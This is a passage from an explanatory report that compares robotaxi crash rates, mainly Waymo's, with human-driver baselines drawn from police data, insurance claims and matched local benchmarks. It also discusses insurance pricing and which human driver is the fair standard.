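| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
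| Any that injured someone | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's cars have the largest advantage over human drivers in the crashes a driver has most control over, such as running into the car in front or leaving the road. Their advantage is smaller in crashes where another vehicle hits them from behind, and that smaller advantage could be due to chance.

Cyclists are the only group with a ratio above 1, but there were only three such crashes, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. In Waymo's later figures, which cover five times the distance, nine crashes injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65. Nobody died in Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample, but human drivers would have had only 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

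Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main cause of 10. These judgements deserve less trust than the counts because they rely on descriptions the companies write. Jang looked at 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. Given only the company's description of each crash, the language model identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in 7.

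### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's staff compare outcomes that companies must report, such as injuries and airbag deployments, instead of judging each incident. They raise the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) was their first comparison of this kind and covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Waymo had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles against a human baseline of 4.68, or 55% fewer. That is close to the 59% that police involvement suggests for the IIHS sample. Waymo also had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, or 85% fewer, though the journal version put the reduction at 80%. The 0.41 rate is based on only three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance.

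Kusano and colleagues also compared all crashes that caused any damage. Waymo had significantly fewer in three comparisons and no significant difference in three others. The results were inconclusive because the human baselines varied too much. In San Francisco, they ranged from 10.5 crashes per million miles in corrected police data to 64.9 in Cruise's study of ride-hail drivers.

A later paper from the same team, led by Kusano, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and broke it down by eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now updates the comparison as new federal data come out, and by June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles.

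| Per million miles, to June 2026 | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: humans | Airbag crashes: Waymo | Airbag crashes: humans | Serious or fatal injury: Waymo | Serious or fatal injury: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.32 | 1.93 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0 | 0.15 |
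| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.24 | 2.32 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human baseline varies more than threefold. The reduction in each city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, therefore depends mostly on the human figure. San Francisco's human baseline is 3.4 times Phoenix's for injury crashes but only 1.5 times for airbag crashes. Part of that difference is probably real, because San Francisco has more pedestrians and cyclists, and hitting one seldom sets off an airbag. Police there may also record slight injuries more often. Airbag crash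 rates depend less on how police record injuries, and Waymo's rate in San Francisco is still 84% below that of human drivers.

According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, Waymo describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. That fits serious-injury crashes, which human drivers have about 19 times as often as Waymo's cars, but not injury crashes overall, which they have 5.6 times as often.

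The serious-injury count could still rise a little. Waymo includes a crash only when the police report grades someone's injury as serious, and lists the crash as unknown if the report has not arrived when Waymo publishes its data. If the count doubled from three to six, the reduction would be 90%.

Nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars are rear-end collisions. There were 88, compared with 169 at the human rate. In IIHS's smaller sample, another driver ran into the Waymo in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles. The reduction was larger at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 at the human rate. It was also larger for injury crashes with no other vehicle or person involved, with 2 compared with 72.

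These baselines still don't account for time of day, and robotaxis drive late at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used hourly traffic counts from the data company Inrix to match human drivers to Waymo's hours as well as its streets. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and about 3 to 6 times at weekends. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver.

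Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark that accounts for time of day. The reduction was the same without that adjustment, so ignoring time of day does not seem to overstate Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that the company's cars avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

### Why San Francisco has two human baselines

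IIHS did not adjust its police-reported injury rates for unreported crashes, while Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of injury crashes. Dividing IIHS's rates by 0.68 should therefore bring them close to Waymo's.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS ÷ 0.68 | Waymo's baseline | Waymo's ÷ corrected IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 1.0 |
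| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 3.6 |

The match in Phoenix is partly luck. For 2022 alone, IIHS's 1.21 is very close to the 1.24 Waymo's team calculated for the county, because the urban area and the county contain nearly the same traffic. IIHS's four-year average is higher mainly because its 2024 rate jumped to 1.61. Crashes barely changed that year, but the federal estimate of miles driven fell by 18%, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's baseline is higher than the county's corrected rate because it is weighted by location. The two increases are unrelated and happen to be about the same size.

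San Francisco's baseline changes at each step between the two methods.

| Human injury crashes in San Francisco | Per million miles |
|---|---|
| IIHS: urban area including Oakland, 2022–24 | 1.27 |
| The same area, 2022 only | 1.39 |
| San Francisco County only, cars and light trucks, 2022 | 3.98 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drove up to June 2024 | about 8.0 |
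| Waymo's baseline for the Bay Area, June 2026 | 6.71 |

Most of the gap comes from the area covered. IIHS used the Census Bureau's urban area, which takes in Oakland and other places around the bay, with 8.2 billion miles of surface-street driving in 2022. The county of San Francisco had 862 million, about a tenth of that. But it had roughly 3,400 of the region's 11,500 vehicles in injury crashes, or 30%. The rest of the region works out at about 1.1 per million miles, so driving in the city was around 3.6 times as risky per mile. (IIHS counted lorries and motorcycles too, so the true share for the city is probably slightly higher.)

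In the years IIHS studied, Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County, so the county is a closer match than the wider region. Waymo's San Francisco crash rate of 1.56 per million miles is 35% below the regional rate of 2.40 for police-reported crashes. It is 73% below the county rate of 5.86, a reduction in line with those in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The weak San Francisco result therefore reflects the inclusion of Oakland's suburbs in the baseline more than Waymo's driving. Teoh and colleagues defend using the wider region because it is easy to define and people drive throughout it. They add that separating out a county's surface-street miles would require its own assumptions.

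Weighting by location explains the next part of the gap. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the county's injury baseline by 38% for Waymo's driving up to June 2024, which would make it about 8.0. Waymo's current weighted baseline is only 15% above the unweighted one, probably because Waymo has since connected its San Francisco service to the surrounding Bay Area and added airports, so more of its miles are on quieter roads. If the service keeps spreading, its baseline should move closer to IIHS's regional figure. Austin's smaller gap probably has a similar cause, since Waymo's service there covers only part of the urban area.

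Waymo's rate in the Bay Area is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 90% below Waymo's own human baseline, 64% below the IIHS baseline corrected for unreported crashes, and 47% below the uncorrected IIHS baseline. Waymo's rate is lower in all three comparisons, but the size of the gap depends on the baseline.

The same problem will come up for deaths once Waymo has driven far enough to compare them. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo. A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's. Across the 50 largest urban areas, surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways. Waymo published these local baselines before it had driven enough miles to be compared with them, which makes it harder to pick a favorable one later.

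### Empty cars, remote help and extra traffic

In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes happened when the car was empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so the fleet's injury rate makes its driving look better than it is.

IIHS's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes that injured someone or where the severity of any injuries was unknown, compared with 6 of the 31 empty cars. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people at the same rate as the occupied cars' crashes, Waymo would have had about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Its reduction relative to human drivers, counted the same way, would be 66% instead of 75%.

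Jang found a larger distortion in the share of crashes that cause injury. Among driverless crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The driverless share rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap, although trips with a passenger may also differ in route, time and speed.

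Waymo replies that its injury count includes cyclists, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Its reduction is 82% for both airbag crashes and injury crashes. Empty cars probably account for some of the injury reduction, but they can't account for most of it. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury can reasonably count as a public benefit, even though it isn't evidence of better driving.

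The correction for unreported injury crashes also makes Waymo look better. Without it, the human baseline falls from 3.77 to 2.56 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% below that lower baseline, which is a harsh test because it assumes that police record every injury crash human drivers have.

Another objection is that the cars are not really driving alone, since they can request advice from a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo has always designed its service this way and counts the advice as part of it. The crash rate is therefore a fair measure of the service that passengers and other road users encounter, but not of how the software would perform without help. The federal reports do not separate remote advice from remote steering, so outsiders cannot examine the question company by company.

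Robotaxis could also add traffic by driving empty between fares or encouraging trips people would not otherwise make. Teoh and colleagues warn that this could reduce or even reverse the public benefit. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. The margin is wider, because at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced to cancel the benefit. But this calculation leaves out any crashes that heavier traffic causes among other drivers.

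### Companies that publish no mileage

Waymo's cars had 488 of the 736 incidents that IIHS examined. Cruise had 141, the robotaxi company Zoox had 53, and all the others together had 54. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's incidents reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars were, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of their reportable crashes in driverless operation, compared with 16% for Waymo's.

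Cruise's cars may have been more dangerous, but these percentages are not enough to establish that. A company whose cars rarely have minor crashes will have a high share of serious incidents, even if it has few in total. Cruise had 32 reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco. Its crash rate would have matched that of the county's human drivers if its cars had covered about 5.5 million miles there, or IIHS's regional baseline if they had covered about 13 million.

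Some of Cruise's mileage became public through company filings with a California regulator. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses these filings, which included about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. Human drivers in San Francisco would have about four police-reported crashes over 750,000 miles, so only a very large difference in crash rates could be detected over that distance. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

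Jang included every company by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The study used 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, of which 828 fell in the years that NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes also covers. The language model sorted each description into NHTSA's own categories. Jang accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash and two definitions of driverless.

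Two types of crash still made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for crashes involving no other road user.

The single-vehicle result is firmer than the left-turn result. Jang checked the model's labels against a separate field in the federal reports and found that the model had put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so the true share is even lower. The reports have no field that allows the same check for left turns. Counting every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn still gave self-driving cars a lower share than human drivers in most versions of the comparison, but not after Jang adjusted the human crashes to match where self-driving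 cars operate.

Jang also found that self-driving cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. Human drivers do both equally often. Excluding the largest operator gave a similar ratio, but left so few crashes that the estimate is very uncertain.

The mix of crash types cannot show whether a company's cars are safe. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 20 of them during left turns, and a self-driving fleet has 300 crashes, 30 of them during left turns. The share of crashes that happen during left turns is half as large for the fleet, but the fleet has 50% more left-turn crashes and three times as many crashes overall.

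The federal files can also mislead anyone who compares companies. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator and Cruise enters a remote operator, so selecting only "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because companies have their cars towed even after slight damage. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes as they did among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of those reversing crashes remained.

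As fleets grow, reading thousands of crash descriptions will soon become impractical. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". NHTSA kept its reporting order in 2026 but did not add a requirement to report mileage. Waymo supports fuller reporting, and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios reported in July that legislation had stalled in Congress.

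## Self-driving cars against insurance-claims baselines

Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage liability claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than human drivers in the same areas, according to a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study covered 25.3 million driverless miles and is still the largest comparison that uses insurance claims, although Waymo had driven more than ten times as far by June 2026.

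The reductions are larger than the 68% IIHS found for police-reportable crashes. IIHS counted every such crash a Waymo car was in, while liability claims mostly leave out crashes that other drivers caused.

### From claims to a rate per mile

The study treats a liability claim as a sign that a driver caused a crash. For human drivers, Swiss Re used private-car data covering more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024).

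Because insurers don't usually know where or how far a car was driven, Swiss Re matched claims to Waymo's service areas by the owner's home zip code and estimated the miles from the typical yearly mileage there. For example, if a zip code has 10,000 insured cars averaging 10,300 miles a year, they cover 103 million miles. If other people make 317 property damage claims against their drivers that year, the rate is 3.08 claims per million miles.

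Waymo knows its mileage exactly. Its claim count includes open claims, which nobody had yet settled or rejected. Both of its bodily injury claims were open, so the bodily injury count would fall to zero if neither led to a payment.

| 25.3 million driverless miles | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's claims | 9 | 2 |
| Expected at the human rate | 78 | 26 |
| Waymo, per million miles (95% confidence interval) | 0.36 (0.16–0.675) | 0.08 (0.01–0.285) |
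| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.08 | 1.04 |
| Human drivers, miles between claims | 325,000 | 960,000 |
| Human drivers, years between claims at 10,300 miles a year | 32 | 93 |
| Human drivers of 2018–2021 models, per million miles | 2.49 | 0.82 |

Verisk's national figures convert to about 2.5 property damage claims and 0.7 bodily injury claims per million miles. Swiss Re's human rates are roughly 20% higher for property damage and 50% higher for bodily injury. City drivers are likely to have more claims, which makes the baseline plausible.

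In an earlier study, published in *Heliyon* in July 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues used the same method on 3.9 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims, against a human rate of 1.11 (Waymo, 2023). The 0.78 rate is based on only three claims. A fleet with a true rate of 0.36 would have three or more over that distance about 16% of the time, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.36 between the two studies doesn't prove that the software improved.

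The earlier study also covered 35.2 million miles of testing with trained staff supervising the software from the driver's seat. According to Insurance Journal (2023), bodily injury claims over those miles were 92% below the human baseline. That result reflects the combined performance of the software and its supervisors.

### Drivers of newer cars

Claim rates in Swiss Re's data fall with each newer model year. Human drivers of 2018–2021 models have property damage and bodily injury claim rates about a fifth below the average for all cars. Waymo's rates are 86% lower than this group's for property damage and 90% lower for bodily injury.

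Waymo presents these newer cars as the latest generation, equipped with automatic emergency braking, lane keeping assistance and similar aids. They are a closer match for Waymo's own cars, which are also fairly new. But their lower claim rate does not show how much the technology helps, because the drivers differ too. Young drivers, who crash most, more often drive old cars. Owners also tend to drive new cars further, so if the mileage estimates missed this, the claim rate per mile for new cars would be too high.

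The choice between the two baselines has little effect on the result. If the long decline in liability claims continued at about 2% a year, human drivers would take about 75 years to go from 3.08 property damage claims per million miles to 0.675, the upper end of Waymo's interval.

### How good a human would have to be

To match Waymo's measured rates, a human driver would need about a ninth of the average rate of property damage claims and a thirteenth of the average rate of bodily injury claims. These ratios are imprecise because they are based on only eleven claims. If Waymo's true rates were at the upper ends of the intervals, 0.675 property damage claims and 0.285 bodily injury claims per million miles, the average human rates would still be 4.6 and 3.6 times as high. For drivers of 2018–2021 models, the corresponding ratios are 3.7 and 2.9.

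No group of good drivers with a published record is as much as 4.6 times better than average. Even thirty years without a claim suggest that a driver is at most 2.8 times better than average.

A single person's record could not establish such a low rate either. The human baseline of 3.08 claims per million miles is about 0.032 claims per driver per year. With a shape of 1 in the insurers' model, which assumes that drivers' claim rates differ a good deal, someone would need about 110 claim-free years before an insurer expected their rate to be 4.6 times lower than average.

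Some drivers may still be that good. In the same model, 11% of drivers have a true rate as low as Waymo's 0.36 if the shape parameter is 1, and 2% if it is 2. These percentages are rough because it is hard to tell a low rate from a very low one using claim records. Some of these drivers would also be safe mainly because they seldom drive.

Someone who drives 10,300 miles a year for 60 years at the average human claim rate would be expected to cause 1.9 property damage claims, with a 15% chance of causing none. At Waymo's rate, the chance of causing none would be 80%.

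### How much the estimates could be wrong

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* notes that the first study's human baseline relied on estimated mileage, which may be inaccurate. The second study has the same weakness. If people in Waymo's areas drove 20% more than Swiss Re assumed, the human rate would be 2.57 property damage claims per million miles instead of 3.08, and Waymo's reduction would be 86% instead of 88%. For the human rate to fall to 0.675, they would have to drive 4.6 times as far as assumed, or about 47,000 miles a year if Swiss Re assumed about 10,300.

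Matching by home address probably makes the human claims rate too low. People who live in a dense district do some of their driving in quieter places, which lowers their claims per mile. When a commuter from the suburbs causes a crash downtown, the claim counts towards the suburb. Weighting by where Waymo drives raised the police-reported baseline in every city, and would probably raise the insurance baseline as well.

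The human miles also include freeways, while Waymo's cars drove almost entirely on surface streets in the study. For cars and light trucks in 2022, the national rate of police-reported crashes was about 20% higher on surface streets than on all roads. If claims follow the same pattern, the right property damage baseline is nearer 3.7 than 3.08, and Waymo's advantage is slightly larger than the study found. Freeway driving will complicate later comparisons because the mix of roads can change abruptly. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that Waymo temporarily stopped driving on freeways in November 2026 after California regulators imposed new restrictions.

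Swiss Re's baseline covers private cars, but a robotaxi works more like a taxi, driving long hours on busy streets and stopping constantly at the kerb. A baseline of taxi and ride-hail drivers might be higher because the work is harder, or lower because the drivers have more practice. The nearest substitute in the published data is Waymo's trained drivers, who had 2.22 claims per million miles. The driverless fleet's rate is less than a third of that, even at the upper end of its interval.

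Empty robotaxis distort comparisons based on liability claims less than those based on police data. Liability claims cover injuries to other people, so the human baseline excludes drivers' own injuries, and Waymo gets no advantage from having no driver who could be hurt. It does get a small advantage from trips without passengers.

Late claims could raise Waymo's count. Injured people in California, Arizona and Texas generally have two years to sue, and much of Waymo's driving was recent when the study appeared because its mileage was growing so fast. There had been more time for claims to be filed against the human drivers in Swiss Re's data. But Waymo would have to end up with 17 bodily injury claims, instead of 2, before the difference from the expected 26 stopped being statistically significant.

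Some of the gap between Waymo's claims and the human baseline could also come from better evidence instead of better driving. Waymo's cars record every crash on several cameras, so the company can show when another driver was at fault. An insurer defending an ordinary driver often has only two conflicting accounts, and may pay a small claim because a dispute would cost more.

The IIHS study gives a rough check on that possibility because it assigned blame without using claims. Waymo's cars mainly caused, or may have mainly caused, 10 reportable crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06 crashed vehicles per million miles, which implies that human drivers mainly caused about 2.3 crashes per million miles if one driver is mainly to blame in each. Waymo's rate is 91% lower, close to the 88% from claims, although the judgements of blame relied on Waymo's own crash descriptions.

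Four of the six people who wrote the 25.3-million-mile study worked for Waymo, which also supplied the fleet's claims and miles. Swiss Re supplied the human data, and outsiders cannot recalculate either set of figures. But Waymo would have needed 61 property damage claims, instead of the 9 it reported, for the difference from the 78 expected of human drivers to be within the range of chance. Hiding more than fifty claims would be difficult, since each has a claimant and most would follow a crash that Waymo had to report to the federal government.

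The errors that can be estimated are small compared with the difference in claim rates, and several of them make Waymo's record look worse than it is. The study is therefore good evidence that the cars cause far fewer claims than human drivers, but weaker evidence on whether the reduction is 80% or 95%.

### How insurers price self-driving fleets in 2026

Insurers have not simply cut their prices by 90%. Waymo buys insurance for its fleet as a group, as a taxi company does, instead of car by car. Fortune (2025) quotes Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of both Swiss Re studies, as saying "Waymo is the driver".

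For its European launch, Waymo has an agreement with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, that covers fleet insurance, general and product liability, and claims handling (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). Product liability insurance pays when a defect in a product causes harm. It matters more for a self-driving car because a driving mistake can be a software fault.

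PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 American states have liability rules for autonomous vehicles, and that the minimum cover a company needs ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

An insurer's expected cost is the number of claims multiplied by their average size, but the Swiss Re studies measure only the number. A large company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit than a private driver, whose policy usually caps what the injured person can collect. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is an extremely large jury award.

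A single large verdict could outweigh the savings from Waymo's lower rate of bodily injury claims. The average payment on such a claim is about $24,000. At the study's rates, Waymo would have had about 260 fewer of these claims than human drivers over 271.3 million miles, saving roughly $6.3 million. A $100 million verdict would cost about 16 times that. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* cites a nine-figure award against Tesla in Florida in 2025, over a 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. Most of that award was punitive, and a human was driving with Autopilot's assistance, so it is not a direct precedent for robotaxis. But even a small chance of such an award is enough for an insurer to keep its price high.

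Insurers also object that they lack data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones. Eleven claims are enough to show a large difference from human drivers but far too few to set a separate price for each city.

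*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* sets out how an insurer could price a city with little data. It uses an actuarial formula that blends a city's own record with the average of all cities:

estimated rate = weight × the city's own rate + (1 − weight) × the average rate

The weight on a city's own crash rate rises with the number of miles driven there. The paper applies the formula to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.59 per million miles on average. Austin's own rate was 10.15, but it had only 7.3 million miles, so its weight is 0.12 and its estimate is 6.12. Phoenix, Waymo's largest market, had 46.6 million miles and a rate of 2.90. Its weight is 0.46, which gives an estimate of 4.37, and more than half of that estimate still comes from the average.

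Crash rates are much harder to estimate for new cities. The paper bases its estimates on existing cities with similar streets, and its 95% interval for Miami is 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. Its central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver, from 0.7 to 1.2, also look too low, since rates in existing cities range from 2.9 to 10.15. The calculation appears to leave out the effect of Waymo's current software version, which multiplies the model's rate by about six. Including it would give central estimates of roughly 4 to 7.

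An insurer also cannot use crash reports as a substitute for claims. The paper puts federal crash reports at about 5.4 per million miles and liability claims at about 0.43. The first figure is higher because the reports include every crash regardless of fault. Insurers have to start from the claims rate to price liability cover, and only Waymo and its insurers know how that rate has changed since 2024. The paper adds that each software release can change the risk, whereas the risk of a population of human drivers changes slowly.

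At least one insurer discounts automated miles in private cars. Lemonade charges Tesla owners about 50% less per mile while Full Self-Driving is on, according to PYMNTS. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. The discount is weak evidence of the system's safety, because people may use it mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Lemonade may have corrected for this, since it can see how its customers drive.

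Goldman Sachs estimates that insurance will cost about $0.23 per mile in 2040, down from about $0.50 in 2025 (InsurTech Magazine, 2025). The 2025 figure is probably closer to the cost of insuring a commercial fleet than a family car, since it comes to more than $5,000 a year at 10,300 miles.

Most cars will have human drivers for years, so most ordinary car insurance claims will still involve them. The actuarial firm Milliman expects cars that can drive themselves without a human to make up less than 3% of insured American vehicles by 2035, and to shift personal car insurance revenue by less than 2% (Cueto, 2026, *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption*).

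## Which human driver should be the standard

The average local driver is the right standard for judging whether self-driving cars reduce crashes in a city. A sober, careful driver is a better standard for deciding whether to let a car drive itself, or whether to allow it on the road. British law and the newest UN rules use the careful driver, but neither gives a crash rate for such a driver.

The choice of standard matters most for cars that are only a little better than average. Suppose a fleet crashes 20% less often than the average driver. By Goodall's estimate, sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash 33% less often than average, so the fleet would crash about 20% more often than those drivers.

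### The case for the average driver

The argument for using the average has three premises:

- The fair comparison for a self-driving car is the driving it replaces.
- The local mix of drivers does that driving, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.
- The total number of crashes matters, whoever has them.

If these are all true, a city gains from any self-driving fleet that crashes less often than the city's drivers do on average. Waiting for a car as good as the best drivers would allow crashes that a better-than-average car could have prevented. Goodall cites Sparrow and Howard, who go further and argue that self-driving cars should become compulsory once they are safer for other road users than the average human driver is.

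### What a robotaxi ride replaces

A robotaxi passenger might otherwise have driven, called a ride-hail driver, caught a bus or stayed at home. The average driver is a good standard only if the people who switch to robotaxis are typical. If a passenger would have driven home drunk from a bar, the safety benefit is larger than a comparison with the average driver shows, and it may be smaller if they would have called a sober ride-hail driver.

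Self-driving cars can reduce or increase crashes depending on which drivers switch to them. If a typical mix of drivers switches to a fleet that crashes 20% less often than the average human driver, crashes over those miles fall by 20%. If only careful drivers switch, crashes over their miles rise by 20%, while drunk drivers keep driving.

Buses are a much stricter standard. In Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017, car occupants died about 19 times as often per mile travelled as bus passengers. A robotaxi would need an occupant death rate about 95% lower than an ordinary car's to be as safe as a bus.

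Matched baselines adjust for the streets a fleet uses, and some also for the time of day, but they don't adjust for how the fleet's passengers would otherwise have travelled. The average human crash rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for a whole city but a poor one for a particular passenger.

### Drunk and distracted drivers in the average

Goodall objects that average crash rates include illegal driving, so a car that merely matches them is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall concedes that society accepts some of this risk, since new cars don't need speed limiters or alcohol detectors. But police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving, and Goodall thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a car that crashes as often as a driver who occasionally breaks the law.

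But a fleet that replaces drunk drivers prevents the crashes they would have caused. Teoh and colleagues consider both baselines legitimate. The average describes how people actually drive, and an ideal driver describes how well a person could drive. They used the average partly because it is quick and simple to calculate. Goodall's objection is a good reason not to use the average as a test of driving skill, but not a reason to reject it as a measure of public benefit.

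A careful driver would be worse off switching to a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average human driver. But careful drivers can keep driving, and they are safer when careless drivers switch, because other people's mistakes cause many of the crashes that careful drivers are in.

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on average. A driver who crashes a third to a half less often than average would have about 1.9 to 2.5, so Waymo's rate is still 64% to 73% lower. This assumes that good drivers avoid injury crashes to the same degree as the minor crashes and claims behind the third-to-half estimate, but the gap between good and average drivers may be larger for injury crashes.

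### Who bears the risk

Total deaths can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Goodall gives the example of self-driving cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They save a net 900 lives, yet people may reasonably reject them because they make car occupants safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Similarly, a drop in minor crashes would not excuse a rise in severe ones.

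Waymo's cars have not shifted risk in this way so far. Over 271.3 million miles, they were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in 93. For motorcyclists, the figures were 8 and 43, and the reduction for cyclists was similar.

That record covers one company. An overall crash rate cannot reveal a shift like the one in Goodall's example, so a regulator would have to compare each group of road users separately for every fleet, which takes many more miles of driving data.

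### Failures that a crash rate can miss

Self-driving cars also make mistakes that few human drivers make. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA has told self-driving companies to keep their cars from interfering with emergency crews.

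Strange mistakes by self-driving cars need separate attention because the crash rate doesn't capture all the harm they can do. It does count the crashes they cause, and a person hurt in one is no worse off than a person hurt by an ordinary mistake. But a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may hit nothing, so the delay appears in no crash statistic, even if a patient dies. Driving past a stopped school bus doesn't affect the crash rate until a car hits a child. The same software fault can also recur across the fleet before the company fixes it.

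Teoh and colleagues make the related point that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". American law already treats the two questions separately. NHTSA can order a carmaker to fix a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if the car meets every performance standard. A fleet could have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that its maker could easily repair. Its lower crash rate is a good reason to let the fleet keep running, but the maker should still fix the fault.

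### Deploying early or waiting

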